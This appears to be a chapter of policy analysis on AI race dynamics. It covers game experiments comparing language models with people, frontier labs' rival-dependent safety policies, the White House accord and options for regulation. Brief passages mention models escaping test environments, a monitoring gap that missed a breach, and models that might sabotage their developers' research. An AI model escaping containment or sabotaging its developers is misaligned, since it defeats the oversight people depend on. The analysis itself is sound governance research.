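If falling behind does make people less careful, a lab that holds back may become less careful too, because its own restraint puts it behind. Suppose two players copy each other's last move and have both been playing unsafe. If one plays safe twice in a row, the other will copy it and both will then play safe. But the player who switched first is now half a step behind, and any lead at the end wins all 100 points, so it will lose the prize unless its rival later loses that lead.

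### Language models in the same game

Language models have since played the same race. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, compared seven models with the human participants, having each model play against a copy of itself. The paper's title calls them frontier models, but five of the seven are small, fast versions. The researchers also trained a separate statistical program to predict each group's next move from five facts, such as the rival's last move, the gap in progress and the maximum risk. The last column shows which fact the program relied on most:

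| Player | Unsafe play in the first five rounds | Main predictor of the next move, with its share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap in progress (44%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move (51%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk, in effect |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None clearly; gap in progress has the most weight (33%) |
| Humans | 56% | Rival's last move (48%) |
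| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | Maximum risk (35%) |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | Between 73% and 83% | Rival's last move (34%) |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk (40%) |

GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe about as often as people were, but apparently for different reasons. The rival's last move accounted for only 7% of the weight in predicting its choices. A lab facing opponents like these would therefore learn little from how often they took risks, and would need to know whether they responded to restraint.

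When a model plays against a copy of itself, it is hard to tell whether it is responding to its rival. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Both copies did this, so the rival's last move seemed to predict the next one, but the level of risk explained both. Claude Sonnet 5's resemblance to people may partly have the same cause. Even for humans, the program predicted the next choice only slightly better than guessing, so the 48% is a large share of a small amount of predictive power.

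Several language models responded to risk more strongly than people did. As the maximum risk rose from 10% to 60% and then 90%, Gemini-3-Flash's unsafe play fell from 100% to 72% and then 54%. The evolutionary model behind the human study predicts a much sharper drop at its main settings, from 98% unsafe play at a risk of 60% to 2% at a risk of 90%. Claude Opus 5 came closest to such an abrupt switch, while people showed no sign of one.

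Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, using the two OpenAI models. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of competitors, although Gan's model suggests it should. GPT-5-nano's rate of unsafe play was 16% with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano's stayed between 83% and 87%. This is weak evidence against the theory, because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions.

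A model may not be reasoning about the race correctly. Pham and colleagues tested an older small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. They did not run this test on the seven models in the table.

When the instructions described a company's executive as risk-seeking instead of risk-averse, unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models that received the full range of descriptions. People's measured appetite for risk, however, had almost no relation to how they played. The models' choices are therefore poor evidence of how a human executive would respond to a rival, but they show that an AI system's advice to an executive could vary greatly with how someone described the company's attitude to risk.

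### From players to companies

The most important difference between the human experiment and real AI development is that players in the experiment risked only their own earnings. A careful player therefore had nothing to fear from a reckless rival except losing the race. In the models by Gan and by Fudenberg and Koh, labs share the danger.

Shared danger could make people respond to restraint more or less than these players did. A safe move would protect the rival too, so the rival might be more willing to respond with a safe move. But a player whose rival was already endangering them both might see less point in being careful. The experiment can't show which of these responses would be stronger. It also can't show how rivals react to promises, because players could not make any.

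Real labs don't see each other's choices after every round. They learn of a rival's slowdown late, if at all, and have to judge whether it reflects caution, technical trouble or a lack of money. Executives answer to investors and have far more at stake than a few pounds. They also know who their rivals are and expect to deal with them again, which could make it easier to respond to restraint with restraint.

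These games can test whether competition alone is enough to produce a pattern of behaviour when everyone knows the rules. In a simple race, people took large risks and tended to follow their rivals' choices. Neither the games nor the companies' own conduct shows how much OpenAI would slow down if Anthropic did. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale while Anthropic was still restricting Claude Mythos Preview, but it might have done the same if Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone.

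War games could resemble the real decision more closely. People with experience in companies or government play out a scenario, usually with an umpire who decides the consequences, and they can negotiate, bluff and break promises. Researchers could learn which commitments experienced people find believable and what excuses they use for abandoning them. A few sessions without a comparison group would still provide little evidence of how far rivals slow down on average.

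Domingos and Han suggest adding commitments, monitoring and coordinated slowdowns to future experiments. A direct test of the theories would let one player limit its own speed for the rest of the race and would include a setback that wiped out both players' earnings. Researchers could compare how rivals responded to a binding limit, a promise the player could break, and no promise. They could also vary the size of the prize and whether the restrained player started ahead or behind.

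## Company safety policies that depend on rivals

Since 2023, AI companies have been publishing frontier safety policies, in which they say what they will do if their models become dangerous. Several developers now make these plans depend partly on what their competitors do. Nobody has yet run an experiment on how rivals respond to a binding promise.

### A promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) published the first of these documents, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, which Anthropic based loosely on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Claude 2, its model at the time, was at level 2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was not yet likely to cause a catastrophe. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and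 survive without human help.

Each level required stronger protection against theft and misuse. If Anthropic became able to build a more dangerous model before it could protect that model properly, it would pause training or delay the release. It planned to test for danger at least every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as more chips. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

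In a footnote to its policy, Anthropic said it would not treat a model as safer just because other companies' models were equally dangerous, since that could start a "race to the bottom". In an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic could loosen its own restrictions, but only in consultation with governments. The promise was also revocable, because the board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body.

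### How other developers followed

When Anthropic announced the policy, it hoped to provide "useful inspiration" to other companies. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework that December. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, becoming the third frontier company with such a policy, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. That month, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such policies, and four more joined later.

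METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers with published policies as of that December: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. All twelve described safeguards for released models. Nine set conditions for halting a release and eight set conditions for halting development, but only six did both.

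It is hard to tell how much of this was imitation of Anthropic. METR had helped devise and promote the idea, so the companies were partly working from a common template. After Seoul, many had also made a promise to governments. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require large developers to publish such policies.

### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

The policy did affect what Anthropic built. In May 2025 the company turned on its level 3 protections, including filters for requests about chemical and biological weapons, because it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite of the policy, writes in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he thinks Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks on these topics without something like the policy.

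Anthropic also narrowed its level 3 security standard that month so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously left out only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the biological threat came mainly from large numbers of users, not from the few employees who might be able to steal a model.

By then Anthropic had also reversed its rule about rivals. A footnote in the May 2025 policy allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic's reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". In that case, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Karnofsky says the policy always allowed for changes if other developers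 did not make similar commitments, but the 2023 exception for rogue states was much narrower than the 2025 footnote.

The next levels looked far harder to meet. Karnofsky writes that people generally understood the policy to require protection against state-backed attackers, and that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to be ready in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or doing something with a similar effect.

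In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which attributes the change to a "collective action problem". Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

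Anthropic (2026) also blamed unclear evidence and slow governments. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not show that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A company that paused on such evidence might not persuade anyone else to act.

Karnofsky also worried about honesty within the company. If Anthropic found that a model had crossed the next threshold, it would have to slow down or pause, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements, but the incentive is a weakness of strict promises. For example, if a strict safeguard would remove 90% of a danger but the company admits to the danger only 30% of the time, the safeguard removes 27% on average. A milder safeguard that removes half of the danger, and that the company triggers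 80% of the time, removes 40%.

The new policy separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. It also requires Anthropic to keep a roadmap of publicly stated safety goals, grade itself on them, and report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

### Anthropic's promises about competitors

Some promises to delay remain in an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". It covers three situations:

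| Situation | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead with a highly capable model | "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | To make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay as needed until it can, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead" |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | "strong evidence" that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and to delay as needed until it does |
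| A competitor has a better safeguard | "strong evidence" that the safeguard is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost | To make "a significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The appendix does not commit Anthropic to delay if careless rivals are close behind. Anthropic may then go ahead with a dangerous model on the grounds that its contribution to the total risk is relatively small. If it does, its risk report must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe its efforts to encourage regulation. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve these reports. When the comparison with rivals plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

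Anthropic has since revised the policy four times. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps the three promises in the same words. In April Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations. Anthropic (2026) described this as a clarification, since it had always been free to pause. Rivals can't rely much on the addition, because it doesn't commit Anthropic to pausing.

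The July revision changed the definition of "highly capable", which determines when the first two promises apply. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also qualifies if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is automating the research. For example, if effective compute normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold in a year. AI could make research much faster without meeting this second test if something else, such as a chip shortage, kept the overall pace of progress steady. The promises to delay might therefore take effect later than some readers of the February version expected.

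Even then, Anthropic's promise for when it leads may rarely apply. It resembles the behaviour of the leader in the pacing model, who waits on the threshold while a rival catches up. But OpenAI released a model with comparable hacking skills within weeks of Claude Mythos Preview. In a race that close, Anthropic would seldom have clear evidence that nobody else was about to catch up, so the promise applies mainly when a delay would harm Anthropic least.

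### What OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta allow

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version from April 2025, allows the company to lower its safeguards in response to a rival. The rival must have developed or released a system with dangerous capabilities without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI must be able to "rigorously confirm" this. OpenAI must also meet three conditions:

- It judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
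- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to prove it.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* summarised the clause as "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that this drew criticism at the time. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

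OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or their delegate decides. OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members and can act without it, although the board can reverse the leaders' decisions. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the group.

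Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions without OpenAI using this clause. When the group judges whether a release's safeguards are good enough, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including rivals' dangerous models and how well they are protected. The three conditions do not apply to that judgement, so a careless rival could make a release look more acceptable without OpenAI acknowledging this publicly.

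Google DeepMind makes a similar allowance in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026. When people could misuse a model for weapons, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation, the company considers how capable and well protected other public models are. If they are similarly capable and have few protections, the company writes, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It may also accept its existing security against theft if that matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models, whereas OpenAI would have to keep its protections stronger than the careless rival's.

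Google DeepMind makes these assessments itself, and the passage does not require it to announce when a rival's conduct has affected the result. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

The allowance for weakly protected public models does not extend to models that could automate AI research. This distinction makes sense because refusing to help a criminal may prevent little harm if the criminal can use an equally capable model elsewhere. But a model that might sabotage its developer's work adds danger even if a rival has a similar model.

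Rivals can also affect whether a developer classifies a model as dangerous. OpenAI measures help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's May 2025 policy used the online resources of 2023, so a rival's newer model doesn't change either baseline. Meta instead bases its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, according to the extracts that METR collected. If a rival's model already offered the same help, Meta could conclude that its own model did not reach the threshold, and so might not need the extra safeguards.

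### When a matching rule supports caution

Making safeguards depend on rivals is not necessarily a weakness, because it can give those rivals a reason to be careful. In the two-lab prisoner's dilemma, each lab gets 3 if both are careful and 2 if both cut corners. If only one cuts corners, it gets 4 and the careful lab gets 1. If Lab A promises to be careful whatever happens, Lab B gets 3 for being careful and 4 for cutting corners, so it cuts corners. If A instead promises to do whatever B does, B gets 3 for being careful and only 2 for cutting corners, so it does better by being careful.

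This works only if A can tell what B is doing. Let *d* be the probability that A notices when B cuts corners, and *m* the probability that A wrongly concludes that a careful B is cutting corners. B's average payoffs are then

being careful: 3 − 2*m*

cutting corners: 4 − 2*d*

B does better by being careful if *d* − *m*, the rate at which A notices real lapses minus its false alarm rate, is greater than one half. If A notices 80% of real lapses and has a false alarm 20% of the time, B gets 2.6 for being careful and 2.4 for cutting corners. If false alarms rise to 40%, being careful is worth only 2.2, so B cuts corners even though A would probably catch it. False alarms reduce the benefit of being careful because B can be punished for lapses it did not commit.

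The rule for what to do without evidence matters too. Anthropic promises to match careful rivals only once it has strong evidence that they are careful. OpenAI may loosen its safeguards only once it has confirmed that a rival is careless. If neither company can tell what the others are doing, OpenAI's clause leaves its safeguards in place, while Anthropic's second promise does not require any delay. Two labs with Anthropic's rule could both be willing to wait and still go ahead, because each lacked evidence about the other. (Anthropic would still have the protections it plans to keep whatever its rivals do.)

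Anthropic's promise also becomes harder to trigger as the number of rivals grows, because it requires evidence about every rival at or near the same level. If each rival has an independent 90% chance of being careful and able to prove it, the chance that all of them meet both conditions is 73% with three rivals and 59% with five. Once one rival fails, the others cannot trigger the promise by being careful, so it no longer gives them a reason to be careful.

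### How one lapse could spread

Suppose five labs protect their models to a level of 80 out of 100, and one then drops to 40. If the other four had OpenAI's clause, the third condition would allow them to drop to just above 40. They could go no lower unless that lab did, but the least careful lab would have set the minimum for the others.

OpenAI's first condition is supposed to prevent this by barring the company from loosening its safeguards if that would meaningfully increase the overall risk. But each lab would judge only its own change. Suppose the first lapse raises the yearly chance of severe harm from 1% to 10%, and four other labs then loosen their safeguards, each adding 1 percentage point. Each of the four could call its own contribution small, but together they would add 4 points, almost half as much as the original lapse.

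A mistaken belief that a rival has lapsed could have the same result. Suppose two careful labs each check the other four times a year, and each check has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a lapse. A lab that makes this mistake loosens its safeguards, and the other sees this and does the same. The chance that both are still careful is 66% after one year and 29% after three. If more rigorous checks reduced the error rate to 1%, the chances would be 92% and 79%. The allowances at OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not require a lab to restore the stronger safeguards if the rival improves or turns out to have been careful. With such a requirement, a mistake might cause only a temporary lapse.

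These allowances probably do little to deter a careless lab. A threat works only if carrying it out would hurt that lab. If OpenAI weakens a filter only where this adds little danger, the careless lab may lose some customers but will face no other penalty. The clause mainly spares OpenAI the commercial disadvantage of being more careful.

### Objections to the retreat, and the defence

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research organisation GovAI welcomed Anthropic's risk reports and roadmap but worried that other companies would use the rewritten policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It still concluded that being honest about constraints was better than leaving in place promises that a company would not follow.

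Karnofsky expected the rewrite to upset people who thought Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and he accepts that the company was responsible for that impression. He also considers the objection that the first company to abandon such a promise could start a race to the bottom. He replies that dropping the promise at the last possible moment could have sent a much worse signal than a planned revision.

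Another worry is that regulators might dismiss Anthropic's recommendations for the industry as empty talk, because the company admits in version 3.0 that it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. Karnofsky answers that regulators might instead conclude that they can't leave safety to the companies, and he considers both conclusions mostly true.

Anthropic's main defence is that a lab that stops will lose its influence and its capacity for safety research. This is more convincing for a pause of several years than for one of a few months, during which the company could keep its staff and go on selling its existing models. Even with those losses, a pause would not necessarily make the world less safe. In Gan's race, one lab that nearly stopped still lowered the total risk, so the lost influence and research would have to outweigh that benefit. Any lab that believes it is more careful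 than its rivals can also make the same argument for carrying on, and if they all do, none of them will stop.

Karnofsky gives a different defense of the change. He does not believe that a policy like this would make any frontier company slow down much on its own, so he sees little harm in admitting it. But a promise can influence rivals even if they doubt it. In a stag hunt, a modest increase in the chance that one lab will be careful may be enough to change another's decision. Anthropic gave up whatever influence its promise had on rivals when it withdrew it.

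He also argues that the prisoner's dilemma does not describe today's race, because some companies close to the frontier would treat another lab's pause as an opportunity. But a rival in a prisoner's dilemma would do that too. These companies would differ from that rival if they preferred a race even to a pause that everyone joined. In that case, no matching rule could persuade them to pause, and only outside pressure would.

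Anthropic could instead have kept the promise until it had to break it. METR's 2023 proposal for these policies included an exception for a developer whose rivals were creating unacceptable risks. The developer could keep developing AI if it had tried every other way to stop those rivals, but it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky doubts that this announcement would have caused alarm while the evidence of danger was still ambiguous. He thinks other developers would have learned that they could scrap their commitments "as soon as they're sufficiently inconvenient".

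### What rivals copied

The evidence that companies imitated one another is strongest for the publication of safety policies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within eight months of Anthropic's, either before the Seoul summit or so close to it that they must have begun work earlier. Adopting a policy placed little burden on companies while its hardest requirements still lay in the future.

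Some evidence suggests that companies also copied practices. Anthropic reports that some companies adopted biological weapons filters similar to its own. But such filters allow companies to release models, so several companies could have adopted them independently.

It is less clear whether companies copied each other's retreats. OpenAI added its clause about rivals ten months before Anthropic dropped the unilateral pause, and METR had recommended some such flexibility in 2023. The similar clauses may reflect shared advice and similar commercial pressure. In the three months after Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI kept its framework, and Google DeepMind added a lower tier of danger thresholds and a stricter security standard to its own.

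After its policy stopped requiring a unilateral pause, Anthropic still restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and paused some training after that summer's security incidents. OpenAI also paused training that summer. Those pauses followed specific failures and lasted weeks or months, so they do not show what either company would do if safety required it to stop for years while a rival continued.

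## Rules that bind every developer

A lab whose safeguards depend on what its rivals are doing has to judge their behaviour, and it can judge wrongly. A rule that binds every developer would largely remove the need for that judgement. How much such a rule slows the race depends on whether it governs safety effort or speed.

A rule on safety effort requires every lab to test more, spend more on safety research or submit to audits. A rule on speed limits how fast labs may advance, for example by capping the share of compute that goes to capability research. In Gan's model of a three-lab race, each month of head start raises a lab's expected value by about 2.5% because it improves the lab's chance of winning the commercial prize. If a government doubled every lab's safety budget, this gain would stay the same and labs could still pursue it. A speed limit would also leave the gain unchanged,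 but labs could no longer legally pursue it. Other policies, such as requiring labs to publish their discoveries, would reduce the gain.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. They agreed to set up four layers of controls and audits:

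| Layer | Who is responsible | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Teams that run the controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from hacking into other systems |
| 2 | A separate internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems |
| 3 | An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
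| 4 | An independent committee of the board | Oversee the other three layers and receive their reports |

The clause about hacking followed a summer in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed that models had gotten out of their test environments. The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards.

The accord contains no penalties and creates no new legal duties. In the passages quoted by Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the signatories say every company is "responsible for developing its own technology safely" and that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The accord does not limit how fast a company develops AI or require it to publish its audit results. No Chinese developer signed.

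### What audits do to a race

Gan argues that the accord can lower risk but will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up. Any benefit must come from greater safety effort, and labs offset part of it by going faster. Even if every lab spent a quarter of its compute on safety, the risk in a race would be 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule on speed. This would not change if Congress made the four layers compulsory. A voluntary pledge on speed would not help much either, since each lab would gain by breaking it.

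Supporters of the accord have not answered this argument directly, and most of them don't want a slower race. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" the same day he vowed not to "stifle" AI. His adviser David Sacks credited him with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety. Amodei signed too, but told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

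The summer's incidents suggest a stronger defence. OpenAI already had monitoring that would have caught the Hugging Face breach in time, but it wasn't using it in the tests where the trouble began. An auditor who asked which tests the monitors covered might have found the gap, and closing it would have taken little new research and probably little time. In Gan's model, safety depends on how much labs have learned, so a lab can't fail by leaving a known safeguard switched off. Gan acknowledges that the model does not measure monitoring and oversight. If much of the danger comes from labs not using safeguards they already have, the accord could achieve more than the model implies.

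That would depend on the auditors. The companies choose their own, and outsiders, including rivals, may never see the findings. So an audit does little to help a careful lab convince its rivals that it is careful, unless the lab publishes the results itself.

### The requests for a slowdown

Two months before the accord, many of the signatories' own employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to build "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research. Willison counted 1,324 names on it a few days after its release on 28 July, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

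The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes the signatories' request as one for the ability to brake if necessary, and notes that they disagree among themselves. They did not ask for a pause, so a government could grant everything they asked for without slowing any developer down. But it would then have ways to measure progress and check compliance, which any limit on the pace of development would need.

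Company leaders had been moving in the same direction. Axios reports that on 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. The company disclosed at the time that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code. In July Altman said that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording. On 4 September the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged labs to coordinate, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They called joint efforts to pace development "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe". Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all backed a slower pace that month, but the accord their companies then signed doesn't mention pace.

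The companies did not slow down while they waited for a rule. On the day of the accord, OpenAI launched products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, and Altman said the company would postpone its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". A lab that would welcome a delay for everyone can still lose by slowing down alone, so continuing to launch products is not necessarily hypocritical.

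### Profits, antitrust law and foreign rivals

One objection is that established labs want a speed limit because it would protect their profits. They would benefit in Gan's model, whose payoff formula implies that moving from the race to the common rule multiplies each lab's expected value by about 3.3, almost entirely because the lab is more likely to survive. An investor who ignored the possibility of catastrophe would calculate a loss of about 12%, because the payoff arrives four years later. A lab that believes in the danger therefore has both selfish and public-spirited reasons to support a rule, and observers cannot tell from its support which matter more to it.

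The formula leaves out some people who could be worse off. Customers would wait longer for better models. Axios reports that about 40% of the US stock market is tied to AI, so a slowdown could also hurt people who don't use chatbots. If every lab has to move at the same pace, a lab that is a year behind can't catch up. A cap on capability would be better for labs that are behind, because they could reach the cap while the leaders waited.

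Antitrust law is a problem if labs try to agree on a pace themselves. Competition authorities are suspicious of rivals that agree to hold back output, and an agreement to delay better models could look like the same thing. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal, would have a developer pause related work if its model failed a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would pause too until they had adequate precautions. In a survey of 51 experts that the proposal cites, 93% agreed that labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but the proposal identified antitrust law as a serious obstacle.

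Even the meetings planned under the White House accord may raise antitrust concerns, according to a law firm's note that Gan cites. US Justice Department guidance leaves some room for cooperation, because under it qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting are judged by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. Gan sees a case for treating agreements on research pace differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless, since executives who meet to discuss pace could also discuss prices.

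A limit imposed by law would largely avoid this problem, since the companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with each other. But legislation is slow, and Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello.

A domestic law would not bind foreign rivals. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower that starts six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion initially supplies 81% of its progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy as the gap narrows, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six. A country that paused alone would therefore have more time than its lead suggests, but not several years.

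A domestic rule can also raise the risk to the world if the follower keeps racing. Gan tests a rule that caps the risk the leader may take each month. It makes a catastrophe in the leading country less likely but delays the leader mostly towards the end of the takeoff period. The follower can then catch up when both countries have highly capable and dangerous systems, which raises the total risk. The objection about China therefore applies partly to particular rules, and a government could answer some of it by choosing when the delay falls.

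### Sanctions and rewards

Governments could also punish carelessness instead of regulating speed. Han and colleagues later extended their model of a race between SAFE and UNSAFE labs to include sanctions that slow unsafe labs down and rewards that speed safe ones up.

In the earlier example, a safe lab needs 100 rounds to reach a prize of 10,000, and an unsafe lab moves 1.5 times as fast. Without the small profits along the way, two safe labs average 50 a round each. If the chance of a setback is 60%, two unsafe labs average only 30 each, but labs may still play unsafe because a single unsafe lab beats a safe one to the prize. If a regulator slows every unsafe lab by slightly more than a third, a safe lab gets there first, so playing safe is better whatever the rival does. Both labs then switch to playing safe, and their average rises from 30 to 50.

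The same sanction would work just as well if the chance of a setback were only 20%. But two unsafe labs would average 60 each at that risk, so switching to safe development leaves each of them 10 worse off, a result Han and colleagues call over-regulation.

The sanction is over-regulation only if outsiders have little to lose. At a 20% risk, two unsafe labs together earn 120 a round and two safe ones earn 100. If each race carries one chance of a setback, the sanction is worth having when the public would also lose more than about 6,700, or two-thirds of the prize, in a setback. A catastrophe that harms millions of people would cause a far larger public loss.

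Han and colleagues found that rewards avoid over-regulation. If safe labs receive enough help to move as fast as unsafe ones, two safe labs average 75 each, which is more than unsafe labs earn at either level of risk. But somebody has to pay for the help, and the result depends on the assumption that a safe lab is equally safe at any speed. In Gan's race, speed itself creates danger, so a reward that makes careful labs faster could undo part of the benefit.

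The same researchers also studied voluntary commitments, in which labs choose whether to promise to act safely and face a sanction only if they break the promise. Such commitments can prevent over-regulation because labs can decline to sign when the risk is low. The White House accord is voluntary but includes no sanction for breaking it.

### The price of compute

A government can influence every developer at once through the price of chips and electricity. In Jensen and colleagues' model, more expensive compute makes a race between identical developers safer only if the safety tax is high.

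Suppose a levy doubles the price of compute, and developers with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster keep spending the same amount in the same proportions. With a heavy safety tax (θ = 1.5), their chance rises to 91.4%, but with a light one (θ = 0.5), it falls to 88.3%. So the regulator needs to know how quickly systems become harder to control as they get stronger, which is a main point of disagreement among researchers.

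A subsidy for safety compute alone is less risky. If it halves the price of that compute and developers don't change their spending, they get twice as much of it, performance stays the same, and the chance of avoiding disaster rises to 92.7% for any value of θ. But developers might use the subsidy to cut their own safety spending, and they would have an incentive to relabel ordinary research as safety research. The government would also have to decide who receives the money. Jensen and colleagues found that giving it to the more productive developer often helps more than giving it to a weaker rival, but that a developer with only a slight advantage can be the wrong choice.

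### Fewer labs, or a public one

A race among more labs is riskier in both Gan's model and the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, so governments could try to reduce the number of labs by allowing mergers or licensing only a few developers. Either policy would give enormous power to whoever ran the remaining labs and would weaken the pressure to keep prices low.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, limits on compute can backfire when there are few labs. A government that merged labs and then restricted their compute could therefore undo some of the good the mergers did. The limits would be more likely to help in an industry with many labs.

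The same economists suggest that a cautious public project could also change how private labs behave. Such a project would add a competitor unless the government bought an existing lab. In Gan's three-lab race, holding one lab's capability share at 10% lowers the risk from 75% to 68%, and a state-owned lab could accept the lower profits more easily than a listed company. It might become less cautious, however, if ministers came to see it as the country's entry in a race with China.

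### Publishing every discovery

In a paper on labs, Gan finds that complete openness about capability research would slow the race as much as a common rule does. If every lab had to publish each capability finding immediately, all labs would work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead and speed wouldn't improve any lab's chance of winning the prize.

Publication also makes each lab take account of all the danger it creates. When three labs share a frontier, extra research by one lab advances it a third as far as the same effort by all three would, so it saves a third as much time and adds a third as much danger. Because both shrink by the same fraction, the lab weighs danger against delay exactly as the whole industry would. It accepts another month of delay if the month reduces the total hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, compared with 8.3 in the race. On average, labs put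 0.06% of their compute into capability research, the same as under a common rule.

Gan treats this as an ideal case and gives three reasons why real publication would fall short of it. First, labs might publish late. Under Gan's contest formula, a lab that kept a three-month head start over two rivals would raise its chance of winning the prize from 33% to just over 38%. Second, labs might keep some research private, which would give them a reason to hurry again. Third, foreign rivals could read whatever the labs published, which the model leaves out.

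The last reason is probably the most serious. Publication would speed up a follower that depends mainly on diffusion, and could also help criminals. Labs are currently trying to reveal less. Claude Fable 5, for instance, has filters to prevent competitors from copying it. A rule requiring labs to publish only their safety findings would be easier to accept, but it would not remove the advantage of being first.

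### What inspectors would have to see

A speed limit leaves every lab with a reason to cheat. Suppose three labs follow Gan's common rule and would all finish the takeoff period after 69 months. If one of them secretly gained a month, better odds and an earlier payoff would raise its expected value by about 2.75%, while the extra danger would lower it by less than 0.1%.

Deterring this would take a fine of about $75 billion for each month gained, if inspectors had an even chance of catching the lab. That estimate uses OpenAI's valuation as a rough measure of what a lab stands to gain. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking funds at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, which would make a month's head start worth about $37 billion.

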